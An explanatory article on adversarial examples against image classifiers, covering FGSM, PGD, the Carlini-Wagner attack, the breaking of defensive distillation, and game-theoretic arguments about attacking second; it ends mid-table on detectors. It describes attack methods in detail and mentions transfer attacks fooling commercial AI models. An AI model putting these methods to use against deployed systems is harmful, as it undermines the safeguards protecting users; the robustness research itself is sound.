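# Adversarial Examples and the Advantage of Attacking Second

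## Adversarial examples, evasion and poisoning

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most often it is an image with a change too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the familiar example of a classifier that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Attackers can use such inputs to get spam past a filter or malware past a scanner. Adversarial examples also expose failures that ordinary testing would miss but a deliberate search may find quickly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

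An evasion attack alters the inputs to a finished model, while a poisoning attack tampers with the data used to train it. The attacker therefore goes second in evasion and first in poisoning, and whoever goes second can respond to what the other has already fixed.

### What an image classifier computes

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. A 32×32 picture has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 3,072 values in all, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The classifier turns this list into one score per class and outputs the highest-scoring class.

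The simplest classifier is linear. Johnson (2022), in slides for a University of Michigan lecture, writes it as f(x, W) = Wx + b, where x is the column of 3,072 values, W is a table of weights with one row for each of ten classes, and b holds one constant per class. To get the score for "ship", the classifier multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight in the ship row, sums the results and adds the ship constant. A neural network stacks many such steps with simple nonlinear functions between them.

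Training a network requires a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss function, L. The loss is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label y, and grows as that probability shrinks. For each weight, the training software computes how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together, these rates are the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

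An attacker can use the same calculus but hold the weights fixed and calculate how the loss changes with the pixels. The gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image. The sign of each number shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, also computes this list efficiently. A single calculation therefore gives the attacker the direction to change every value to raise the loss, at least for very small changes.

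### Budgets and access

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, which would reveal nothing about the classifier's weaknesses. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

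The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit different kinds of changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could make that same change, or could instead take three values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest unchanged.

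Neither norm describes real attackers well. A malware author cares that the program still runs, and has no reason to care how far it has moved from the original under either norm. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based setting highly limited but defend it because it gives researchers something exact to test, and because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker.

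Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular one, such as "benign" for a malicious file.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming white-box access with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its enemies know how it works. The defender may still keep a secret similar to a cryptographic key. For instance, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense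 of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker can see the network, its weights and the defence. If the defence makes random choices while classifying, the attacker knows the probabilities of those choices but not their outcomes.

### A linear example

For example, a linear classifier might output a single score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". It gives a 32×32 colour image a score of 0.9. Its 3,072 weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

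For a linear score the gradient is simply the list of weights, so the attacker can read the best move straight off. Wherever the weight is positive, lower the pixel value by 8/255; wherever it is negative, raise the value by 8/255. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, and together they move it by

ε × (average weight) × (number of values) = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

The new score is 0.9 − 0.96 = −0.06, and the cat has become a dog. (The sum assumes that every value has room to move. One that is already at 0 cannot go lower.)

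Each pixel in this example shifts the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but there are thousands of them, and the attacker can make every change push the score in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general argument that the ℓ∞ size of a change does not grow with the number of input values, but its effect on the score can. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. If every weight in the example had size exactly 0.01 and a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.017, some fifty-five times less than under the attack.

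Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was a large one, 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, though these images are close to pure black and white and people can still read the altered digits. The authors suspected that neural networks behave linearly enough to fall to the same trick, and proposed a one-step attack on them, the fast gradient sign method:

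x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. With a budget of 0.1, it made one network misclassify 87.15% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes.

### Projected gradient descent

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step is all the attacker needs. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, and the direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and computing the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive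 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, slightly simplified, the attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats, for an ℓ∞ limit,

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

- xₜ is the image after t steps, and y is its true label.
- L(xₜ, y) is the loss, which the attacker wants to make large.
- ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values of the current image.
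- sign keeps only the direction of each entry, plus or minus. Under an ℓ∞ limit it costs nothing to move every value equally far, so the attacker does.
- α is the step size, usually a fraction of the budget.
- Proj, the projection, pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it.

Suppose a value started at 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the value has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, the next step raises it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign, and the projection shortens any total change that exceeds the budget. The name "projected gradient descent" is a little confusing because the attacker is increasing the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative of the loss.

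To test how well PGD finds the worst change within the budget, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about the networks they tried, but they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. PGD can miss such points, so a model's accuracy against it is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

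RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, includes an undefended CIFAR-10 network for comparison. Its accuracy is 94.78% on clean images but 0.0% under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

### Where the idea came from

Evasion attacks are older than the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, traces early ones to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Two groups independently developed gradient-based versions in 2013.

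Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They limited how much the attacker could change the original file, and compared an attacker who knew the trained model with one who had to train a stand-in on similar data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of barely altered pictures "ostrich".

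They also tested whether random noise would work as well as designed changes. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while designed changes about one-sixteenth as large left none. More surprisingly, the examples often fooled models they were not made for, a property called transfer. Examples built for one small network fooled another, with a different number of units, on 20.3% of digits, while larger random noise fooled it on none. Transfer gives a black-box attacker some hope of fooling a model with examples built on a stand-in.

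### Who acts when

Evasion and poisoning happen at different stages of a model's development and use. The table compares evasion with the kind of poisoning in which the attacker must release altered images before training begins.

| Stage | Evasion attack | Poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The attacker does nothing. | The attacker alters training images and releases them. |
| Training | The defender chooses a model and its defences, then fixes them. | The defender chooses how to train on the images, perhaps already knowing the attack. |
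| Use | The attacker studies the fixed model and designs an input for it. | The model classifies ordinary, unaltered images. |

Committing here means fixing a choice that the other side can then respond to. The defender commits first in evasion attacks, while the attacker commits first in poisoning attacks.

An evasion attacker works on a fixed model, while a poisoner must account for how each change to the training data changes the trained model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) notes that this makes poisoning attacks harder to derive. Some attacks combine poisoning and evasion. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a pattern to some training images and later shows the same pattern to the finished model. A poisoner who knows that a company will run the same training program on whatever data it collects also faces a defender who has, in practice,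 already committed.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes the order of moves central to its argument. The paper studies tools that people use to alter their photos before posting them, so that a face-recognition model trained on the photos will later fail to recognise those people. In the poisoning literature, the person protecting their privacy is called the "attacker" and the company training the model is the "defender". Once the company has copied a photo, the user cannot revise the alteration, but the company can keep changing how it trains. The paper describes this as a game in which, each round, the user posts new photos and the trainer may use everything it has collected so far.

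They then consider a user who instead changes their appearance in front of a finished system, and reach the opposite conclusion. They write that evasion attacks "favor the attacker" because "the defender must commit to a defense" and the attacker can adapt to it. They make this claim in a single sentence, citing Tramèr and colleagues. The claim is about timing, and its force depends on what the attacker does with the second move.

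Researchers call an attack that uses that move properly an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define it as one built after the defence "has been completely specified", using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model, the stated rules on what the attacker may know and do. If the defender then revises the defence, an adaptive attack must take account of the revision. A non-adaptive attack ignores the defence, as when a researcher runs PGD with its usual settings against a new system and reports that it failed. Carlini and colleagues consider such a test necessary but of "very limited utility", because researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences, and a new defence may stop those attacks without removing the adversarial examples they search for.

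## What the order of moves changes

Game theory can measure the advantage of moving second exactly. Let acc(f, δ) be the share of images that model f classifies correctly under attack δ, which assigns a permitted change to every image. The defender wants this number high and the attacker wants it low, so the game is zero-sum.

If the defender commits first, the attacker sees f and picks whichever δ harms it most. A careful defender expects this and chooses the model with the best worst case. If the attacker commits first, the defender sees δ and picks the model that copes with it best. The two resulting accuracies, called the values of the two games, always satisfy

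max over f of [ min over δ of acc(f, δ) ] ≤ min over δ of [ max over f of acc(f, δ) ].

The left side is the accuracy when the defender commits first, and the right side is the accuracy when the attacker does. To see why the inequality holds, let f\* be the model the defender chooses when going first, and δ\* the attack the attacker chooses when going first. The accuracy of f\* under its worst attack cannot exceed its accuracy under δ\*, because δ\* is one of the possible attacks. Its accuracy under δ\* cannot exceed that of the best model against δ\*.

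A player who moves second can always ignore the opponent's move and make the one they would have made if they had gone first. Seeing the opponent's move therefore never hurts, though it may not help, since the two sides of the inequality can be equal.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make a related statistical argument that the defender has a significant advantage when the attacker goes first. If the attacker's procedure does not depend on the defender's model, it produces inputs from a fixed distribution, however elaborate the procedure is. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them. If the procedure uses the defender's weights, there is no fixed distribution to learn, because retraining the model changes the inputs that the attack produces. The advantage of moving second still has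 limits, because no amount of training would separate cats from dogs if an attack could make their images identical pixel for pixel.

### Two classifiers and two changes

A small game shows how large the gap can be. The attacker may apply either change a or change b to a single image. The defender has two classifiers, both of which label the unaltered image correctly. Classifier A errs only on change a, and classifier B errs only on change b.

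| | Attacker applies a | Attacker applies b |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | wrong | right |
| Defender uses B | right | wrong |

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the matching change and accuracy is 0. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the other classifier and accuracy is 1. The classifiers and changes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the order of moves.

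The defender can recover some of this loss by tossing a fair coin between A and B after the image arrives, and hiding the result. Even if the attacker knows the coin is fair, either change now fools the defender only half the time, so accuracy is 1/2. A biased coin would do worse, because if the defender uses A with probability q, the attacker's better option succeeds with probability max(q, 1 − q), which is smallest at q = 1/2. An attacker who has to go first can also choose between a and b by a hidden coin toss, and the defender then cannot do better than 1/2. Once both sides may randomise, the order of moves no longer matters in this game.

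An accuracy of 1/2 is poor protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. Suppose the attacker gets five attempts, the defender makes a fresh draw for each, and one success is enough, as it is when getting a malicious file past a scanner. The attacker fails all five times with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, so succeeds at least once with probability 31/32, or about 97%.

A single draw that the defender keeps is even weaker if the attacker can see the results, because the attacker can try a, then b, and is certain to succeed by the second attempt. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar difference in a setting where people adjust their own details to get a favourable decision. Hiding a fixed classifier works less well once those people pool their observations, but openly committing to a random mixture keeps its advantage. By pooling, people can learn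 only the probabilities, which the defender has already disclosed, so they still can't predict the next draw.

If the defender also has a third classifier, C, that is right on both changes, the defender picks C and accuracy is 1, whoever goes first. If there is no C and the attacker has a third change that fools both A and B, accuracy is 0 in either order, and the coin does not help. Order matters in this game only when every classifier is fooled by some change but no single change fools them all.

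### Training for the attacker's reply

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, tried both orders of moves on networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. They attacked a network with the fast gradient sign method, then retrained it on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, which is called adversarial training. They then attacked the retrained network and retrained it again, repeating this for 80 rounds. The table gives the percentage of digits each network misread, with an attack budget equivalent to 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1.

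| Network | First attack | Second attack | Fresh attack on this network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.3 | 56.6 | 98.3 |
| Retrained once | 1.5 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Retrained twice | 84.1 | 1.7 | 76.4 |
| Retrained 80 times | 35.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Minimax defence | 6.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

The first retraining cut the error on the first attack from 98.3% to 1.5%, as Gilmer and colleagues' argument would predict for an attack that stays fixed. A fresh attack then raised the error to 89.2%. The second retraining countered that attack but brought back most of the weakness to the first one, so retraining against the latest attack did not build a general defence.

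The last row is Hamm and Mehra's own method, which chooses the weights with the attacker's reply in mind. Ordinary adversarial training treats the attacked images as fixed while it adjusts the weights. Hamm and Mehra account for the fact that changing the weights will also change the attack. For a gradient attack, this amounts to minimising

f(u, Z) + (γ/2) · ‖∂f/∂Z‖²,

where u stands for the network's weights, Z for the attacked images, f for the average loss on them, and γ for the strength of the penalty. The second term is large when small changes to the images would raise the loss steeply, which is exactly what the attacker's next step would exploit. With this penalty, the worst error against any of the gradient attacks they tabulated was 14.4%, compared with 35.2% after 80 rounds of retraining.

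However, the method prepares the network only for the kind of attack used in training. Hamm and Mehra also trained a small neural network to produce the changes, and at the same budget it made the minimax network misread every digit. Even at a third of that budget, it caused 49.8% errors, while the gradient attack caused 2.5%. The inequality above takes the minimum over every permitted attack. Training covers a much smaller set, so an attacker who moves second can choose an attack outside it.

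### When the attacker has costs

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering this way. The email provider commits to a filter, and the senders, treated as a single player, respond by altering their messages. The provider looks for the filter that works best after the senders have made their own best reply. If the senders moved first, the provider would know how the messages had changed and would face only a simple training problem.

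Their game is not zero-sum. Altering a message lowers the sender's payoff in proportion to the squared distance the message moves in the filter's feature space, and a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what the provider wants. The inequality above does not cover such games, and going first can even be an advantage. If two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants, the one who books first gets their choice.

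Two-level problems like this are hard to solve, even when every part of them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable with several assumptions:

- The filter's score is linear in the features.
- The senders' loss is smooth and convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped.
- The senders can reach any point in the feature space.
- The senders really do choose the reply that costs them least.

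The convexity assumption generally fails when the attacker is purely hostile, meaning that its loss is the negative of the defender's. The main theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of attacker assumed in most research on adversarial examples.

They tested the filters on four collections of real email, training on 400 old messages at a time and testing on later ones. In comparisons with a statistically significant difference, their best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. Against a filter built on the assumption that both sides move at once, it won 16 times and lost 14. Anticipating the senders clearly helped, but assuming that they moved second added little. The test could hardly have shown a larger benefit from that assumption, because the messages came from an archive and nobody had written them in response to these filters.

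Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, defend the simultaneous version. They think that assuming the attacker knows everything about the model is usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies do not publish full details of their defences. They accept that the Stackelberg version fits better when the attacker can learn about the model before acting.

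### Mixtures of classifiers

The order of moves doesn't matter in a zero-sum game that has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices that neither side would want to change alone. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that no such pair exists in a two-class problem where the attacker is penalized slightly, either for each input it alters or for how far it moves the input.

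Roughly, the argument is that the attacker alters only the images close enough to the decision boundary to be pushed across it, because changes are penalized. Suppose the attacker pushes all the nearby cats over to the dog side. Any images left in the strip just inside the cat side are then dogs, so the defender would do better to label that strip "dog". But that moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. The two sides can go on like this forever. The inequality is therefore strict in this game, so an attack designed without seeing the classifier always does worse than one tailored to it.

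The proof assumes that both classes can occur anywhere in the input space and that the attacker faces a penalty. Pinot and colleagues show that without the penalty, the attacker and defender can reach a stalemate. For example, if the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push both towards the middle without moving the best boundary.

They also proved that a mixture can improve on any single classifier in this game. The mixture mostly uses a classifier h₁ and occasionally a second classifier h₂, which is the best reply to the best attack on h₁. When the attacker incurs a penalty for each image it alters, the proof gives h₂ a probability smaller than that penalty. The penalty for a change that fools only h₂ then exceeds the attacker's expected gain, so the attacker doesn't make it. Without a penalty, the attacker has no such reason to hold back, and the usual tests on image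 classifiers limit how much an image can be changed but don't penalize changes within that limit.

Pinot and colleagues nevertheless reported a large gain in such a test. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their mixture had 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) traced the apparent gain to a weakness in the attack. The adapted PGD raises the average loss of the two classifiers. Suppose the attacker can fool one classifier by moving left and the other by moving up. The average gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move within the budget may fool neither, even though either move alone would have worked half the time.

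Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's expected accuracy. When they rebuilt the defence with a small network, its robust accuracy was 61.1% under the adapted PGD but 40.7% under the new attack. A single adversarially trained network of the same design had 45.7% under PGD, so the mixture was less robust than one network alone.

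They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, which resembles the game with A and B. If every change could fool only one of the three, an equal mixture of them would have kept at least two-thirds of its clean accuracy, but it scored 14.9% under the new attack. For many images, a single change could therefore fool two or three of the networks, even though changes designed for one network rarely fooled the others.

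In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack. Let p be the share of images for which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if

p > |η₁ − η₂|.

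When it does, a fair coin is the best choice, and the mixture's error rate is ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). For A and B, η₁, η₂ and p are all 1, so the error rate is 1/2, as before. The result holds for any pair of classifiers and any closed and bounded set of permitted changes.

It also limits what a defender can achieve. If each of two classifiers errs on 54% of attacked images, no mixture of them can have an error rate below 27%, and a mixture can reach 27% only if no single change to an image ever fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that transfer makes p hard to raise in practice. The condition is especially hard to meet for mixtures built by Pinot and colleagues' method, because the attacker can fool the second classifier on every image, while the first keeps some of its accuracy.

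### When both sides randomise

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) removed the penalty and let both sides randomise. They proved that the two orders then have the same value. The lowest error rate a defender can guarantee by announcing a mixture equals the highest error rate an attacker can guarantee by announcing a random attack. The defender may not reach this value exactly, but can get as close to it as desired. The proof requires the loss to be bounded and to satisfy a mild continuity condition, which ordinary neural networks with continuous activation functions meet. In principle, a defender who can use any mixture of the available classifiers removes the attacker's second-move advantage completely.

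The shared value can still be bad for the defender. Meunier and colleagues give an example with points on a line. One class sits at 0, the other is split equally between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. Two classifiers each err on every point under attack, but mixing them equally lowers the error rate to 3/4. To fool the mixture on a point at 0, the attacker has to guess whether to move it left or right, just as in the game with a and b. But the attacker can move every point of the other class to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong, so randomising doesn't reduce the error on that class.

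Finding the best mixture also takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the worst change for each image, which Meunier and colleagues describe as usually NP-hard. They used approximations to train mixtures on CIFAR-10, and these mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long.

Whether a defender needs to randomise depends on which classifiers are available. To reconcile the conflicting results, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give conditions under which a mixture beats every classifier in the set it draws on. They also show that, with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as the mixture, though it may lie outside that set. In the small game, that classifier is C. CIFAR-10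 has ten classes, and there is much less theory for problems with more than two, as Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a practical way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add random noise to each input. The defender draws many samples of the noise in advance, fixes them, and takes a majority vote of the resulting answers. This makes sense when most draws give the correct answer, and the defender then doesn't need to keep the draws secret. It would not help the defender who has only A and B, because their votes would tie.

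### What the order does not explain

The game partly supports Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' claim that evasion favours the attacker because the defender has to commit first. The order of moves explains the gap between the two values, but not why A errs on change a or why the defender has no C. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, in which thousands of tiny effects add up, may explain such errors, and it does not depend on who moves first.

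The problem also occurs outside machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people can fool hand-written classification rules and human judges, for example with camouflage. They treat adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

A robust classifier may also exist but take too long to run. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) constructs a task like this, in which a classifier has to tell random strings of n bits from the output of a cryptographic generator, a program that stretches a random seed of n/2 bits into n bits that look random. The generator has at most 2^(n/2) possible outputs among 2^n strings, so almost all random strings differ from every output in many bits. A classifier with unlimited time could check every seed and would usually be right even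 after an attacker had flipped some of the bits. But the generator is secure, which means that no efficient program can do much better than guessing. The task is only loosely comparable to image classification, because efficient programs fail at it even on unaltered strings, while image classifiers do well until someone attacks them.

The two values are defined assuming that each side finds its best reply, but an attacker using PGD may fail to do so even when moving second.

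## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2016 to 2017

Defensive distillation stopped the existing attacks from finding most adversarial examples but did not remove them, although for several months it seemed to have done so.

### Training at a high temperature

The last step of most image classifiers, the softmax, turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Defensive distillation adds a constant T, the temperature, to this step:

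Fᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score for class i and Fᵢ is its probability. T is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. If two classes have scores of 5 and 0, the first gets a probability of 99.3% at T = 1, but only 51.2% at T = 100.

Researchers had devised distillation to shrink large networks, by training a small network on a large one's probabilities instead of on the original labels. The probabilities carry extra information. For a badly written 7, a network might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1". Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned the method into a defence by using two networks of the same size:

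1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on every training image at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train the second network on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

They expected the softer labels to stop the network from fitting its training images too tightly. They showed that, for given scores, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. Their intuition was that the sensitivity would stay low when the temperature was set back to T = 1, because the weights do not change, but they said this needed further analysis.

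They tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few influential pixels, altering at most 112 values per image. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. Training at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

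Papernot and colleagues had considered an attacker who knew about the defence, but wrote that it was "not clear how he could exploit this". They reasoned that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model.

### Why the gradients vanished

During training, the softmax divides every score by T, so at T = 100 the network learns scores about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. When the defender sets T back to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of the scores summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

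Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one. The runner-up's probability in the distilled network is about e^(−500), or roughly 10^(−217). 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10^(−45), so the computer rounds the runner-up's probability to 0 and the correct class's to 1.

A probability p changes with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. Backpropagation multiplies by such rates to compute the gradient at the pixels, so an attack that uses the probabilities gets a gradient of zero and has no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10^30, and had taken this as a sign that the network was smoother.

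But multiplying every score by 100 does not change which one is highest. If distillation did nothing else, the network would give every image the same label as before, so it would have the same adversarial examples.

The first break needed only small changes to the original attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the scores by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified how the attack chose pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network output the target class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

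Dividing by T did not repair every attack. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

They then built a more general attack that avoids the softmax altogether. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, whereas this attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Its ℓ2 version minimises

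‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

- δ is the change to the image x, and ‖δ‖ is its ℓ2 length.
- Zᵢ(x′) is the score for class i before the softmax.
- κ sets how far the target must lead the other classes, and is usually 0.
- c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label rather than keeping the change small.

If "cat" scores 8 and the target "dog" scores 3, then f is 5. The gradient shows which pixel changes would close that gap, however large the scores are. When κ is 0, f reaches zero once the two scores are equal, and raising the "dog" score further doesn't lower it.

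If c is too small, the attack leaves the label unchanged, and if c is too large, it changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore finds c by binary search, and Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds with 10,000 gradient steps in each. A single c works throughout a run only if the gradient of f stays at a similar size. For one loss based on probabilities, they found that the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image, so a c large enough at the start of a run was far too large near the end. They compared seven loss functions, and the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best.

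The attack succeeded on every image they tried, on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Data | Measure of change | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
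| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes needed to fool the network grew by about 80%. Still, the resulting ℓ2 change of 0.60 is only about a third of the ℓ2 change from moving every value in the image by 8/255.

As they raised the temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the older attack's success rate fell rapidly, as in the original paper, but the size of the change that their own attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

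They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples on an undefended network and transferring them to the distilled one. Raising κ makes the first network misclassify the examples by a wider margin, and such examples transfer more often. With κ at 40, examples made on an undefended MNIST network fooled the distilled one essentially every time. Transfer still works against far larger systems. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary PGD on public image models to fool commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

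The new attack may have been stronger than it needed to be to break distillation. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) argues that simpler, earlier targeted attacks can also get past the defence. The algebra partly supports this. A targeted attack usually tries to lower −log Fₜ, which changes with the target's score at a rate of Fₜ − 1. When Fₜ is close to 0, that rate is close to −1, so the gradient doesn't vanish if the program computes the loss from the scores and never rounds Fₜ to zero. The Carlini and Wagner attack nevertheless stayed relevant longer than the defence it was built to break, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as a stronger benchmark than the fast gradient sign method.

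In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original defence, both by transfer and by better optimisation. They attributed the second weakness to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. Their new version kept the temperature at 1 and added an "outlier" class for inputs on which the first network was uncertain. On MNIST it withstood many of the smaller changes, but some settings of the Carlini and Wagner attack still succeeded, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by about one percentage point.

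### Ten detectors

An outlier class lets a classifier reject an image instead of labelling it. By 2017 many researchers hoped that detecting adversarial examples would be easier than classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten proposed detectors from seven papers.

| What the method measures | Methods tested |
|---|---|
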